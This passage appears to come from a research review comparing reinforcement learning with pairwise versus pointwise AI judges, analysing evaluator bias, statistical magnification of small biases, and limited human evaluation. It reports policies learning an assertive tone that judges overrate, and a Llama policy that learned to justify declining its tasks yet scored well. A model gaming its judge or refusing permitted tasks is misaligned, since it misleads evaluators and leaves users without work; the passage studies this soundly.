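Several of these studies evaluated their policies by having a model compare two answers, which is also how they trained some of the policies.

| Study and task | Evaluator | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, chat | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Comparison with another model's answer |
| Yang and colleagues, research reports | Qwen2.5-72B, then Qwen3-30B-A3B | Benchmark score |
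| Zhang and colleagues, travel and research | Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet | Comparison with a reference answer |
| Zhang and colleagues, writing | A language model | Score |
| Wang and colleagues, images | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes or no for each requirement |
| Choi and colleagues, summaries and chat | GPT-5 | Comparison of the two trained policies |

Pairwise tests could favor policies trained on comparisons. If judges overrate an assertive tone mainly when they see two answers together, as Tripathi and colleagues found, a policy trained on comparisons is more likely to learn that tone and would then score higher on a pairwise test.

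A pairwise test can also make a small bias look like a large improvement. Suppose two policies give equally good answers, but one has learned a style that adds 0.03 to the judge's impression on a scale from 0 to 1. With the noise of 0.042 from the earlier examples, that policy wins Φ(0.03/0.042), or 76 percent, of the comparisons. On a benchmark that scores each answer out of 100, the same bias adds three points. Pairwise tests magnify real improvements in the same way, which may partly explain why *ArenaRL*'s lead over GRPO is 25 points on travel planning and only 6.7 on writing. The two leads are on different scales, so the larger one doesn't imply a larger improvement in quality.

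The risk is greatest for *ArenaRL*'s travel and research results, because one of the two evaluators, Qwen3-Max, was also the training judge. Zhang and colleagues report only the average of the two evaluators, but the verdicts of the other evaluator, Claude, would have been more informative alone. The risk is small for GOPO, because both of its policies learned from the same pointwise reward model and neither was trained to win comparisons. Choi and colleagues also tested the smallest policy on IFEval, where a program checks the answers, and the rank-trained version reached higher scores in fewer steps.

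Policies trained on comparisons also score higher on tests that don't use comparisons, by about six points in both *ArenaRL*'s writing scores and *Pref-GRPO*'s image results. The form of the evaluation is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole effect. Policies trained with pointwise judges can also do well on pairwise tests. The Llama policy that learned from a pointwise judge to justify declining its tasks did very well in Arena-Hard's pairwise comparisons of creative writing.

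Human evaluation would help most, but there is very little of it. Zhang and colleagues compared their evaluators' verdicts on travel and research with people's and found 73.9 percent agreement. They conclude that the gains don't simply come from overfitting to the judge. This agreement makes the evaluators reasonably credible in general, but it doesn't show whether their errors favor one of the policies. In *Pref-GRPO*, Gemini matched the majority of five annotators on 83 percent of 400 checks of whether an image met a single requirement. That supports the benchmark more directly, because the annotators answered the same question as the evaluator.

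None of the five papers reports a human evaluation comparing a policy trained on scores with one trained on comparisons. In evaluations of other training runs, blind human comparisons supported the automatic results in *Tournament Style RL*, but people rated Jia and colleagues' two writing policies equal on most prompts.
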